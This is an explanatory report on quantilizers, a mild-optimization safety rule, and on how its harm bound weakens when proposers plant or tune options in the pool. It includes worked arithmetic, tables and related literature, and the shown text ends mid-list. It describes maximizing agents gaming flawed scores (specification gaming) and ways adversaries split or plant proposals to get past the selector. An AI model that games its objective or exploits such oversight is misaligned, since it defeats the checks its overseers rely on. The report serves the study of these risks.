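# Quantilizer safety guarantees when people place strategic proposals in the pool

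## What a quantilizer is and why its safety depends on the pool

A quantilizer is a rule for choosing one option out of many when the only available measure of their quality is imperfect. It ranks the options by that measure and picks one at random from the top fraction, whereas an ordinary optimizer would take the top-ranked option. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced the rule in 2015 and presented it in a workshop paper in 2016. She meant it for AI systems capable enough to find options that their designers never thought of. The damage a quantilizer can do is provably limited, relative to the damage that a random choice among the same options would do. This limit is reassuring if the options are mostly harmless, but it is less clear how much protection the limit gives when people write the options themselves and know how the choice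 will be made.

### The trouble with taking the top score

The selector is whoever makes the choice, whether an AI system or an institution. It gives each option a score, U, that leaves some things out. MIRI's *New paper*, the institute's announcement of Taylor's work, gives the example of a system that trades on the stock market to make money without regard for whether it causes a crash. An option's hidden harm, c, is the damage it would do that the score does not count.

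The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control, an observation now called Goodhart's law. A score that tracks quality well among ordinary options can fail badly among the highest-scoring ones, because a very high score may reflect an error in scoring rather than high quality.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a text generator answers a prompt with one of three outputs. Two appear 49% of the time each, and the third appears 2% of the time. The score gives 60% weight to true acceptability and 40% to a spurious feature. Anyone who checked the score on the generator's usual outputs would be satisfied with it, because the better of the two common outputs scores higher. But the rare output has so much of the spurious feature that it scores highest, so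 a maximizer always picks it.

How bad this gets depends on how capable the maximizer is. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove that under certain conditions a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes an imperfect score of outcomes brings about catastrophe, unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Random behaviour is safe under the same conditions. For example, an agent that knows nothing about an energy grid is unlikely to get a change to the grid's software accepted, let alone cause a blackout. They also prove that a limited amount of optimization can do better than either extreme, which they call Goldilocks' law, but they don't show how much optimization is best. The conditions are strong. The main theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives the agent no information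 about the value of any other. Their method limits optimization with a soft penalty for straying from random behaviour, while Taylor's uses a cut-off, but both aim to optimize somewhat while staying close to something safe.

### The rule and its guarantee

Besides the score, Taylor's rule needs a base distribution γ, which gives each option a probability weight before any ranking, and a fraction q between 0 and 1. The quantilizer ranks the options by score and goes down from the highest until the options it has passed hold a fraction q of the total weight. Then it draws one of them at random, in proportion to their weights. An option a entirely above the cutoff therefore has probability γ(a)/q, and an option entirely below it has probability zero. An option that straddles the cutoff gets the remaining probability.

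When q = 1, no option is excluded, so the rule draws at random from γ. As q shrinks towards 0, the rule turns into maximization over the options to which γ gives some weight, so a smaller q means harder optimization. In the three-output case, the chance of the bad output is 2% at q = 1, 4% at q = 50%, 20% at q = 10%, and 100% once q is 2% or less.

The pattern in those numbers is the whole of the guarantee. Write Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer chooses a. The proof takes two lines:

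1. By construction, Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q for every option a.
2. Hidden harm is never negative, so multiplying by c(a) and adding up over all options gives Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(a)c(a).

The left side of the second line is the quantilizer's expected hidden harm, and the right side is 1/q times the expected hidden harm of a random draw from the base distribution. A quantilizer that keeps the top 10% therefore does at most 10 times the expected harm of the base distribution, and one that keeps the top 1% does at most 100 times. Because the score U appears in neither line, the bound holds even if U ranks the most harmful options highest.

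In a larger example, the pool has 1,000 equally weighted proposals and q = 5%. The quantilizer draws one at random from the 50 finalists, which are the proposals with the highest scores. Two of the 1,000 are harmful by accident because their authors overlooked something. Each would do hidden harm of 100, and the other 998 would do none. A random draw from all 1,000 has expected harm 200/1,000 = 0.2, and the bound is 20 times that, or 4. The quantilizer's expected harm reaches 4 only if both harmful proposals are finalists, which gives a 2-in-50 chance of harm 100. It is 2 if only one is a finalist and zero if neither is.

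How likely is the bad case? If the score has nothing to do with hidden harm, both harmful proposals become finalists about once in 400 times, and the expected harm, averaged over the possible rankings, is 0.2, the same as for a random draw. The bound of 4 is what remains true when the ranking is as unlucky as it can be. The same pool under other values of q gives these worst cases:

| q | Finalists | Highest chance of a harmful choice | Highest expected harm |
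|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 0.2% | 0.2 |
| 50% | 500 | 0.4% | 0.4 |
| 5% | 50 | 4% | 4 |
| 1% | 10 | 20% | 20 |
| 0.2% | 2 | 100% | 100 |

All of this concerns expected harm, but the harm in any single draw is either 0 or 100. For a selector that could not survive a harm of 100 even once, the relevant column is the third rather than the fourth.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates Taylor's result that a quantilizer gets the best guarantee available when all one knows about the hidden harm is its average over the base distribution. If a rule gives some option more than 1/q times its base weight, all the hidden harm might be in that option, and the rule would then exceed the bound. A maximizer over the 1,000 proposals, for example, gives one of them 1,000 times its base weight. Carey points out that many methods that add a bonus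 for human-like behaviour to the score have the same weakness, because they can also choose the same option every time.

The proof requires that hidden harm never be negative, so uncounted benefits may not cancel uncounted harms. Suppose a third proposal among the 1,000 would bring an uncounted benefit of 200. If that counted as negative harm, the average harm over the pool would be zero, and so would the bound. Yet the finalists might include the two harmful proposals and miss the beneficial one, for an expected harm of 4. Carey shows that if hidden value can be unboundedly good or bad, only a plain random draw from the base distribution keeps any guarantee.

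The bound also applies to only one decision at a time. If harm comes only from a particular combination of two choices, two separate draws at q = 5% can make that combination 400 times as likely as two random draws from the whole pool would.

### Where the harmlessness comes from

The factor 1/q multiplies the average harm of the base distribution γ, so the safety guarantee depends on that average. Taylor suggested letting γ be, for example, the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely a person is to take them. MIRI describes the result as a compromise between a human and a maximizer. The quantilizer uses the score to favor good results and γ to favor familiar ways of getting them. A system meant to lower cancer rates could in principle succeed by making more people die of something else first. People almost never do that, so the option has a tiny weight in γ, which stays small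 even when multiplied by 10 or 100.

The post *The AI, the best human advisor* applies the same reasoning to a related scheme. A sealed box holds an AI and an emulation of a human brain, and someone outside wants investment advice that will earn ten million dollars in a year. The human might have one chance in 1,000 of finding such advice. The AI could find it nearly every time, but it may send only a message that the human could have sent with a probability of at least 0.01%. The post argues that a sensible human is almost certain not to send a plan that destroys the world, so a message the human had that much chance of sending should not be such a plan either. This argument depends on the emulation having sensible aims, being told not to try anything crazy, and running for only three weeks of subjective time.

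The theorem assumes that human behaviour is harmless enough, which nobody has proved. Carey states this assumption as a condition he calls k-adequate demonstration, which requires that a random draw from the human demonstrations lose no more than k, on average, through whatever the score leaves out. If this holds and the part left out is never a benefit, the quantilizer's true performance is at least its expected score minus k/q. In the example, k is 0.2 and k/q is 4. The post *when to use quantilization* gives a reason to expect a small k. A teacher may forget to penalize some possible failures, but ought not to forget the mistakes that the teacher often makes. This is plausible if the teacher wants the pupil to do well.

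Carey's own experiments had demonstrators of that kind, and none of them had anything to gain by misleading the algorithm. He and a student volunteer controlled Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, so that algorithms could learn from the recordings, and he used recorded human play for two other games. In all three games, agents that maximized a flawed score gamed it, and the quantilizers had better true performance than these agents. The quantilizer with q = 1% did much better than plain imitation of the players in Hopper, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games.

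Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare the base distribution to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. A random pick is very likely fine, and nobody needs to inspect each apple. They then ask where such trusted distributions would come from and how anyone would estimate the average error in one. They also worry about how to choose q, because adjusting it further seems to keep improving results while the risk grows, until something fails, perhaps suddenly.

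### When people write the options

Human submissions seem like a natural source for a trusted distribution. For example, a city might let an AI system choose its flood plan, but only from entries submitted by residents and firms. These entries form the pool, and if each counts equally, γ is the uniform distribution over them. The AI picks at random from the top 5% of entries.

The residents and firms know this, however. In Taylor's version, γ describes what people ordinarily do when no machine is about to choose among their actions. People enter the flood competition because a machine will choose among the entries, and they have had time to think about what gets into the top 5%. The safety of random behaviour in the model of Marklund and colleagues depends on ignorance of the environment, so it offers no reassurance here, because people who submit flood plans know a good deal about rivers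 and the city council.

The discussion under *when to use quantilization* raised this difficulty with the example of schoolteachers whose pay depends on their pupils' test scores. If a school picks at random among teachers above some score, the guarantee holds only if there is a limit on the total amount of counterfeit performance, meaning scores that don't reflect learning. One participant noted that nobody had a game-theoretic argument for such a limit once the teachers respond to the rule. All of them might exploit the test as far as they can.

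This report distinguishes two kinds of strategic proposal. A planted proposal is one that somebody submits to get a concealed harmful result adopted. For example, a firm might submit a flood plan that protects the city well but whose maintenance annex makes the pumps fail unless the city keeps paying the firm. A tuned proposal is one that its author has shaped to raise its score, whether or not the author means any harm. For example, a resident who learns that the score counts protected houses might redraw the barrier to protect a few hundred more but leave out a hospital, which the score counts as one building.

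*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) draws a similar distinction among the ways other people can spoil a measure. In adversarial misalignment, an agent has its own goals and knows that the regulator will use the measure M = G + X, where G is what the regulator wants and X is error. The agent looks for options that combine a large X with something the agent wants. When the regulator then selects for high M, it also selects for high X, and so advances the agent's goals. Planted proposals are close to this. The cobra effect is named after a story, possibly untrue, that British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. In this case, the regulator's own reward gives people a reason to raise a measure they previously had no reason to care about. Most tuned proposals are of this kind.

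Planting and tuning overlap, since anyone who plants a proposal would normally tune it too. Tuning changes the ranking, and the bound already allows for the worst possible ranking. In the pool of 1,000, tuning alone could make both harmful proposals finalists every time, which would happen by chance only once in 400 times, and the expected harm would still be no more than 4. The expected harm can exceed 4 only if the tuning itself adds hidden harm, as it does with the barrier that leaves out the hospital. Planting, however, adds harm to the pool and so raises the average that the bound multiplies by 20.

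## What the guarantee still says when some proposals are planted

Suppose planted proposals make up a fixed share of the pool, whatever value of q the selector picks. This assumption favors the selector, since people may plant more once they know the rule. But it allows an exact answer, most of which depends on the planted share divided by q.

### The bound for a mixed pool

Let H be the distribution of ordinary proposals, A the distribution of planted ones, and ε the planted share. The base distribution is then a mixture:

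γ = (1 − ε)H + εA

The ordinary proposals include any that are harmful by accident. What follows is a derivation from Taylor's theorem, and it needs little more than the two lines of her proof:

1. The quantilizer gives no proposal more than 1/q times its base weight, so Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q.
2. The planted proposals have a total weight of ε. Adding up the first line over all of them gives a chance of at most ε/q that the quantilizer chooses a planted one. No chance exceeds 1, so the limit is min(1, ε/q).
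3. Expected hidden harm is at most 1/q times the average harm over γ. That average is (1 − ε)E_H[c] + εE_A[c], where E_H[c] is the average harm of the ordinary proposals and E_A[c] that of the planted ones.
4. If no proposal can do more harm than some amount C, then E_A[c] ≤ C, and the expected harm is at most (ε/q)C + (1 − ε)E_H[c]/q.

Planters reach the limit in line 2 by outscoring everyone else. If ε is smaller than q, all their proposals become finalists and make up a fraction ε/q of the finalists' weight. If ε is at least q, every finalist is a planted proposal. The guarantee then adds nothing, because the formula gives a bound of at least C and harm is already capped at C.

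Statisticians call this mixture Huber's contamination model. In *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) describe an adversary who can add bad data but cannot see or remove good data. They mostly work with a stronger adversary, who inspects the whole sample and then replaces a fraction ε of it. The bound above holds against both because it depends only on the final pool that the selector ranks.

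The guarantee also holds no matter how much the planters know. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) defines even its weaker adversary as able to tailor the bad data to the algorithm. Knowing how proposals are scored helps planters reach the bound of ε/q but not exceed it.

If an algorithm can do a statistical task against an adversary who hasn't seen the sample, more data can replace keeping the other entries secret. Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, prove that a simple variant of the algorithm can do the same task against an adversary who has seen the sample. The variant takes a polynomially larger sample and runs the original algorithm on a random part of it. Their theorem is about knowledge of the sample and doesn't address whether to hide the score.

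### One, ten and fifty planted proposals

The pool has 1,000 equally weighted proposals and q = 5%, so there are 50 finalists. Two of the 1,000 proposals would each do harm of 100 by accident. Suppose planters replace some of the harmless proposals with ones that would also each do harm of 100, and tune them to outscore all the others. In the worst case, the two accidentally harmful proposals are finalists too.

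| Planted proposals | Planted share ε | Highest chance of a planted choice | Highest expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 4 |
| 1 | 0.1% | 2% | 6 |
| 10 | 1% | 20% | 24 |
| 25 | 2.5% | 50% | 54 |
| 50 | 5% | 100% | 100 |

A maximizer would choose the single planted proposal for certain, so against one planter with one entry the quantilizer cuts the risk from 100% to 2%. Against fifty entries it is no safer than the maximizer. In between, each further planted proposal adds two percentage points to the risk, and there is no level of planting too small to matter. (In the last row the formula gives 104, which is more than the cap of 100. In fact 48 planted proposals are enough to make the harm bound empty, since the two accidental ones can fill the remaining places.)

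If the planters could not tune their proposals, and those proposals had scores typical of the pool, ten planted proposals would win about 1% of the time, as in a random draw. Tuning can therefore multiply their chance of winning by up to 20.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) contains a close counterpart of this result. An agent observes a reward in each state of its environment, but in some states, called corrupt, the observed reward is false. The agent visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward above a threshold, and stays there. Its chance of ending up in a corrupt state is at most the number of corrupt states divided by the number of states above the threshold. This ratio is ε/q, where ε is the fraction of all states that are corrupt and q is the fraction above the threshold. This bound, too,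 guarantees nothing once there are at least as many corrupt states as states above the threshold.

"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that states with high true reward are common. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, the agent's long-run loss is at most about 0.06 per step, compared with an agent that knows the true rewards. The limit rises to 0.19 for 1% and 0.40 for 5%. These absolute limits are possible only because the loss in a corrupt state can't exceed 1. The number of corrupt states is also fixed in advance, like the planted share here.

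Randomness improves the worst case, though Everitt and colleagues remark that this may seem odd. It helps because corrupt states tend to be the ones that the agent would seek out, and it would achieve nothing if they were scattered at random. Planted proposals are an even clearer case, since the people who plant them deliberately put them at the top.

Everitt and colleagues also describe a problem that arises when the agent samples from whole policies instead of states. If many of the best policies collect their reward from the same corrupt state, choosing among them at random still leads to that state. In the flood competition, the firm with the rigged pumps could submit fifty versions of its plan, each with the barrier in a slightly different place. The selector would then have fifty finalists that all lead to the same pumps. Everitt and colleagues' remedy is to make the sampled policies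 draw their reward from different states, though they call the resulting agent unsuitable for practical use. The bound depends on the total weight of the planted proposals, not on how many distinct ideas they contain, so a single harmful idea can reach any planted share if its author may submit enough copies.

### The price of tolerating planted proposals

Keeping the risk of choosing a planted proposal at or below r requires ε/q ≤ r, so q must be at least ε/r. If the planted share ε is 1%, limiting the risk to 5% requires keeping at least the top 20% of the pool. Limiting it to 1% requires keeping the whole pool, which makes the choice purely random. No value of q brings the risk below 1%, because a random draw from the whole pool already picks a planted proposal 1% of the time.

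To estimate how much a larger q lowers quality, we can assume that the scores of ordinary proposals follow a bell curve and ignore what the planted ones add to the finalists' average.

| q | Finalists' average score, in standard deviations above the pool's average | Highest chance of a planted choice when ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.1 | 20% |
| 10% | 1.8 | 10% |
| 20% | 1.4 | 5% |
| 50% | 0.8 | 2% |
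| 100% | 0 | 1% |

Reducing the risk from 20% to 5% loses about a third of the benefit of selection. Reducing it to 2% loses about 60% in total, and reducing it to 1% loses all of the benefit.

The selector also has to know ε, or at least an upper limit on it, and neither can be inferred from the pool. Diakonikolas and Kane explain why in a simpler setting. If two bell curves have slightly different averages, an adversary can add a little noise to each so that the two contaminated distributions are identical. Even with unlimited data, a statistician then couldn't tell which curve was the original. The selector is in a worse position than the statistician, who can at least see the relevant data, because hidden harm is by definition left out of the score.

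Everitt and colleagues prove a similarly discouraging theorem. If rewards can be corrupted in any way, every agent's worst-case loss is at least half that of the worst possible agent. So a limit on ε has to come from outside the pool, for instance from knowing who may submit proposals and how often. Someone who assumes that the planted share is 0.1% and accepts a 2% risk will set q at 5%. If the share is really 1%, the risk is 20%.

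### What survives and what fails

The relative guarantee is that a quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of a random draw from the same pool. This holds even if every proposal in the pool is planted.

The cap on each proposal's chance of selection also still holds. In the pool of 1,000, no single entry can have more than a 1-in-50 chance, however well its author understands the score. Once a proposal is sure to be among the finalists, a higher score doesn't improve its chance. Under a maximizer, by contrast, the author who understands the score best gets all the reward for understanding it.

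The premise that the average harm is small no longer holds. The reasons for trusting human proposals apply to H, but the guarantee is relative to γ. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) examines a similar gap in AI systems that designers keep close to a "base policy" learned by imitating a trusted policy. Staying close to the imitation does not ensure staying close to the original. The imitator has too little information to rule out some actions that the trusted policy would never take, so it must give them some probability. An agent can then favour those actions without straying far from the imitation.

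A pool with planted proposals has the same asymmetry. When ε is 1%, γ gives each ordinary proposal at least 99% of its weight under H. But a proposal's weight under γ can exceed its weight under H by any factor, because the planted proposals may have no weight under H. Together they have 1% of the weight under γ, and at q = 5% the quantilizer can raise this to 20%.

Any absolute limit on expected harm also fails if harm has no cap. If one planted proposal would do harm of 1,000,000, the average harm over the pool is about 1,000 and the bound is about 20,000. The planted proposal still has only a 2% chance of being chosen, so the quantilizer limits how often this harm happens but not how severe it is.

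### Who moves when

Taylor's proof that no other rule has a better guarantee involves an adversary, so it's easy to mistake it for a proof that quantilizing is the best defence against planters. The order of moves shows why it isn't:

1. The pool, its weights γ and the score U are given.
2. The selector commits to a probability P(a) for each proposal.
3. The adversary decides how much hidden harm each proposal does. The harm may not be negative, and its average over γ may not exceed some budget k.

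The selector tries to maximize expected score minus expected harm. The adversary's best reply is to put all the harm on the proposal with the largest ratio P(a)/γ(a), which makes the expected harm k times that ratio. The selector can limit this harm only by keeping the largest ratio down. If it caps the ratio at 1/q, it gets the highest expected score by giving the top-scoring proposals 1/q times their base weight until the probabilities sum to 1, which is what a quantilizer does. The selector then chooses q to maximize the expected score minus k/q.

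In the pool of 1,000, k is 0.2, so this adversary has 200 units of harm to distribute. The worst they can do is put all 200 on one of the 50 finalists, for an expected harm of 200/50 = 4. They may redistribute harm but not add to it, and the proposals themselves never change.

A planter knows U and writes part of the pool before step 2. Ten planted proposals add 1,000 units of harm and raise k from 0.2 to 1.2. Taylor's theorem still applies to the new pool, but a selector that doesn't know about the planting will have chosen q for the wrong budget.

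If scores are measured in the same units as harm, and one standard deviation in the bell curve above is worth 10 units, then q = 5% is about the best choice without planting. It guarantees 20.6 − 4 = 16.6 units more than the pool's average score. With ten planted proposals, the same q guarantees 20.6 − 24 = −3.4, which is worse than the −1.2 guaranteed by a random draw. Someone who knew about the planting would set q to about 20%, which guarantees 14.0 − 6 = 8.0.

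*Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar distinction between two branches of statistics. In distributionally robust optimization, the environment may shift after the statistician has decided, so the statistician prepares for the worst shift. In robust statistics, the data is already contaminated, and the statistician tries to correct it. Taylor's adversary corresponds to the later shift, and someone who plants proposals corresponds to the earlier contamination.

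Blanchet and colleagues argue that a statistician who moves after the adversary can be more optimistic and look for a plausible clean version of the data. A selector could similarly throw out suspicious proposals before ranking, but it is hard to decide which ones are suspicious. A planted proposal differs from a good one in its hidden harm, which the score doesn't measure, and an excellent proposal would also have a high score. Diakonikolas and Kane note that even in ordinary statistics, outliers in high-dimensional data can shift an average significantly although nobody can identify them one by one.

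### Hidden benefits as well as hidden harms

So far we have assumed that hidden harm is never negative. In Carey's 2019 theorems, proposals may also have uncounted benefits. His limit k then applies to the average net hidden loss of a random draw, which is harms minus benefits.

If no proposal has an uncounted benefit larger than B, quantilizing still has the best guarantee available. The quantilizer's true performance is at least its expected score minus k/q minus (1 − q)B/q. When B is zero, this is Taylor's result, but even a small B makes a large difference. With q = 5% and k = 0.2, allowing benefits of up to 1 per proposal raises the possible loss from 4 to 23. In a pool of 1,000, the 950 proposals that miss the cut could each have an uncounted benefit of 1, which would offset 950 units of harm among the 50 finalists, in addition to the 200 units that k already allows.

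If instead losses are capped at C but benefits are unlimited, quantilizing is no longer the best choice. A maximizer guarantees at least the highest score minus C, and a random draw guarantees at least the average score minus k. Carey proves that no strategy in between can guarantee more than the better of these two. If both losses and benefits are unlimited, only the random draw keeps a guarantee.

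The derivation for planted proposals assumed that harm is capped and that there are no hidden benefits. Under those assumptions, the quantilizer's bound and the maximizer's guarantee both hold. Once ε reaches q, either rule might lose the full C, but the maximizer still gets the top score, so the quantilizer gives up quality without any extra safety.

Which assumption fits depends on the decision. MIRI reports that Taylor found quantilizers behave poorly where ordinary actions tend to have either very high or very low expected utility. Flood plans may be like this, because they influence where people build for decades, for better or worse. Such pools help planters because the benefits of ordinary plans can hide the harm of planted ones. One ordinary plan with an uncounted benefit of 1,000 exactly offsets ten planted plans with harm of 100 each, so a selector that estimated k from the average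 outcome of random draws would find nothing wrong.

### The same contest fifty times

Many selectors choose repeatedly. Suppose each round has a fresh pool of 1,000 with one planted proposal, which is always a finalist and has a 2% chance of being chosen. Over 50 independent rounds, the chance that a planted proposal is chosen at least once is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. That chance passes 50% in the 35th round. With ten planted proposals per round, it is 89% after ten rounds.

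Against a patient planter, then, the quantilizer mostly delays the adoption of a planted proposal. A maximizer would adopt it in the first round, while the quantilizer takes 50 rounds on average. The delay is valuable if somebody is likely to expose the planter in the meantime, or if the selector can recover from one bad choice. Otherwise the selector has to lower the risk in each round, to about 0.1% if the total risk over 50 rounds is to stay at 5%. With one planted proposal in 1,000, that requires a q of about 98%, which means drawing from almost the whole pool.

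If the total harm is the sum of the harms in separate rounds, the relative guarantee carries over unchanged. Fifty choices at q = 5% have at most 20 times the expected harm of fifty random draws. Taylor considered assuming that harm always adds up this way, but warned that the assumption may be dangerous because a combination of choices can also cause harm.

Her example has two games. In each, the player names a number between 0 and 1 and scores that number, the base distribution is uniform, and q is 12.5%. A quantilizer that plays the games separately always names two numbers of at least 0.875. Two random draws would both be that high only 1 time in 64. If all the harm comes from pairs in which both numbers are that high, playing separately is 64 times as harmful as drawing at random.

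A quantilizer that ranks whole pairs by their total score keeps the top 12.5% of pairs, those with totals of at least 1.5. It does at most 8 times the harm of random draws. The extra safety lowers the average total from 1.875 to about 1.67, compared with 1 for random draws. A selector can rank whole sequences only if it has all the options at the start, so a city that receives new flood plans every year can't use this method.

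Taylor's stock-trading example is an extreme case that shows how badly the assumption that harm adds up over trades can fail. Every minute, an AI system either buys or sells one share of Google, and the base distribution is a coin toss. For an unrelated reason, another computer records each sale as a 1 and each purchase as a 0, and after a million trades it runs the resulting file as a program. In the example, the trades happen to spell out the code of a hostile AI. Each trade had a 50% chance under the base distribution, so someone who made the assumption would conclude that this trader was at most twice as harmful as a coin. But a coin would produce that exact sequence with a probability of one in 2 to the power of a million. Taylor notes that quantilizing each trade separately would not lead to this outcome, because it leaves too much to chance.

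### A plan in pieces

Someone who plants proposals could design them to be safe separately but harmful together, whereas nobody in the stock-trading example is trying to assemble anything. Suppose a firm wants to be able to flood a district whose land it hopes to buy cheaply. One of its proposals replaces the city's hand-operated sluice gates with remotely controlled ones, which saves on staff. Another moves the flood control room to the site of a contractor that the firm owns. Remote gates under the city's control are safe, and so is a contractor's control room that operates no gates. Once the city has adopted both proposals, the firm controls the gates.

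Each proposal has a hidden harm of zero when judged individually, so planting adds nothing to a bound calculated from these figures.

Suppose the firm enters one proposal per round, always a piece the city hasn't yet adopted, and that proposal always becomes a finalist. At q = 5%, the firm has about a 26% chance of getting both pieces adopted within 50 rounds. If the city drew at random from the whole pool, the chance would be about 0.12%. Drawing from the finalists therefore makes the harmful combination more than 200 times as likely, although it makes the firm's entry only 20 times as likely to be chosen in any single round.

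Splitting a plan into three pieces lowers its chance of success over the same 50 rounds from 64% to about 8%. So a planter would normally split a plan only if reviewers were likely to recognize the unsplit plan and reject it.

Taylor's theorem still applies to each round if we measure harm given everything the selector has already chosen. Once the city has installed the remote gates, the control-room proposal is harmful by itself and raises the average harm of that round's pool. The reviewers can still stop the plan at its last piece, but only if they judge that proposal by its effect on the city as earlier winning proposals have changed it.

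## How proposers adapt once they know the selection rule

Assuming that a fixed share of the proposals is planted makes the arithmetic easy, but people usually write their proposals after they learn how the selector will choose. The rule can then change what they write, as with the schoolteachers who might all exploit the test.

In the 2019 online exchange about these teachers, one participant suggested that a quantilizer might discourage teaching to the test. Suppose that teaching to the test raises scores but reduces learning, and that good teachers care somewhat about learning. If everyone above a pass mark gets the same reward, good teachers can expect to pass without teaching to the test, so only bad teachers, who would otherwise fail, do it. That would be better than a bonus for every extra point, which gives all teachers a reason to teach to the test.

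This argument holds only if the pass mark is fixed. A quantilizer instead keeps the top 5%, however high the scores are. When bad teachers push up their scores, the cutoff rises, and good teachers who were confident of passing may fall below it.

### Tuning without malice

A small model shows how large this effect can be even if nobody means any harm. The flood competition has 1,000 entries, whose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and q is 5%. An entry's score equals its quality unless its author tunes it. Tuning raises the score by 20 points without improving quality, and it adds 10 points of hidden harm, measured on the same scale as quality.

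In a pool of 1,000 proposals with quality spread evenly from 0 to 100, the top 5% by score become finalists, and tuning raises a proposal's score by 20 points. If nobody tunes, the cutoff is 95. If a random share s of proposers tune, the fraction of the pool above a cutoff t is (1 − s)(100 − t)/100 + s(120 − t)/100. Setting this equal to 5% gives t = 95 + 20s, as long as t is no higher than 100. With 10% tuning, the cutoff rises to 97. The finalists are then 27 untuned proposals with quality of at least 97 and 23 tuned proposals with quality of at least 77, so the 10% of proposers who tune hold 46% of the places.

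| Authors who tune | Cutoff | Tuned share of finalists | Finalists' average quality | Expected hidden harm | Bound: 20 × pool average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95 | 0% | 97.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 97 | 46% | 93.9 | 4.6 | 20 |
| 25% | 100 | 100% | 90 | 10 | 50 |
| 50% | 110 | 100% | 95 | 10 | 100 |
| 100% | 115 | 100% | 97.5 | 10 | 200 |

Once a quarter of the proposers tune, an untuned proposal can't win, no matter how good it is. Even fewer would be enough if they were the 50 proposers just below the original cutoff, with quality between 90 and 95. Tuning would raise their scores to between 110 and 115, and they would take every place.

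When everyone tunes, the finalists are the same proposals as when nobody does, except that each now carries 10 units of harm. The proposers gain nothing from this as a group, but none of them can stop alone. A proposer with quality 98 who stopped tuning would score 98 and miss the cutoff of 115.

A fixed pass mark of 95 would free the best authors from this pressure, as the participant hoped, but the city would do worse. The 200 authors with quality between 75 and 95 could still pass by tuning. If they all did, a random draw from them and the 50 honest authors would have an expected harm of 8 and an expected quality of only 87.5.

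The quantilizer's bound holds in every row of the table, but the pool's average harm now depends on the selection rule. A selector that examined a trial pool before announcing the competition would have found no hidden harm and calculated a bound of zero.

Demski and Garrabrant describe a similar difficulty with what they call adversarial Goodhart, in which agents intelligently manipulate a measure and make it worse. It is hard to detect in advance because adversaries want to wait until testing is over before they start manipulating. The flood authors also have no reason to tune their proposals until the score is used to decide something, though they aren't hiding anything during the trial.

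A better scoring method would not necessarily help. Demski and Garrabrant think we couldn't trust a human's judgment to foresee the flaws in proposals that someone has optimized to look good to that human. The problem would therefore remain even if an AI system judged values exactly as a human does. If the selector scored flood plans exactly as the city council would, proposers would tune their plans to impress the council.

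### Whether a random draw discourages tuning

So far, the number of authors who tune has been an assumption. Whether they want to tune depends on what they gain, and the random draw affects that gain. With N entries, each finalist wins with probability 1/(qN), which is 2% in the flood competition. If the winner gets a contract worth $10 million, becoming a finalist is worth $200,000 on average.

If nobody else tunes, about 200 authors could gain by tuning under either rule. Under a maximizer, an author with a quality of 80 or more could go from almost no chance of winning to almost certain victory, a gain of nearly $10 million. Under the quantilizer, an author with a quality between 75 and 95 would gain a 2% chance of winning, worth $200,000. If tuning costs more than $200,000, the quantilizer removes the incentive to tune.

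If tuning costs $100,000, however, it is still worthwhile, and the comparison changes once tuning is common. If everyone else tunes, all 50 authors with a quality above 95 keep tuning under the quantilizer, because they would lose their 2% chance by stopping. Under the maximizer, an author with quality x wins only if the other 999 are all worse, which has probability (x/100)^999. That exceeds 1% only if x is above about 99.5, so only about five authors have enough at stake to pay for tuning. The quantilizer's random draw makes the reward smaller but gives more authors a reason to tune.

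The cutoff also gives anyone close to it a strong incentive to raise their score. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, a 2026 paper on funding lotteries, gives an example in which two proposals have an equal chance of the last award. A small increase in a third proposal's score brings it into the draw and raises its chance from zero to one in three.

Research on science funding has examined the same trade-off, because several funders already choose at random among proposals that pass review. *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2019) models a large group of researchers who each have one idea and decide how much effort to put into a proposal. A strong proposal takes less effort if the idea is good, so a proposal's strength is evidence of the idea's quality. But effort put into proposals is lost to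 research, except for a portion that the researcher recovers by sharpening the idea.

In an ordinary competition, researchers waste more effort per award as awards become scarce. If reviewers rank perfectly and only one of many proposals can win, the effort of competing uses up the award's entire scientific value. In a partial lottery, a fraction q of proposals qualify and the funder draws the winners from among them. For a given q, reducing the number of awards shrinks each researcher's expected benefit and effort in the same proportion, so the waste per award depends on q, not the number of awards. A quantilizer is a partial lottery with one award, so by this reasoning, a quantilizer with q = 5% wastes as much effort per award as a competition that funds the top 5% of proposals outright.

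Gross and Bergstrom assume that the selection rule doesn't affect which ideas people have, and they measure waste as lost research time rather than hidden harm. Their result still suggests that randomness helps a selector with only one award, and that a larger q helps more, though it also lowers average quality.

In *Optimal Large-Contest Design*, Valvassori Bolgè (2026) studies which rule gets the most total effort from a large number of identical competitors, and the result seems to point the other way. If the organizer can measure effort precisely, and each extra unit of effort is at least as hard as the last, one optimal rule is to set a fixed bar and draw winners at random from everyone who reaches it. All competitors then make the effort to reach the bar. If the prizes went to the best performers, a few people would work extremely hard and the rest would stay out. Rewarding the best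 performers produces more total effort only when performance is a sufficiently noisy measure of effort. If the effort consists of tuning, the rule that the selector adopted for safety may be the one that produces the most tuning.

The bar in that model is absolute, whereas a quantilizer's bar moves with the pool. Similar reasoning about identical competitors nevertheless gives a simple result for quantilizers:

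1. A finalist's expected prize is V/(qN), where V is the value of winning.
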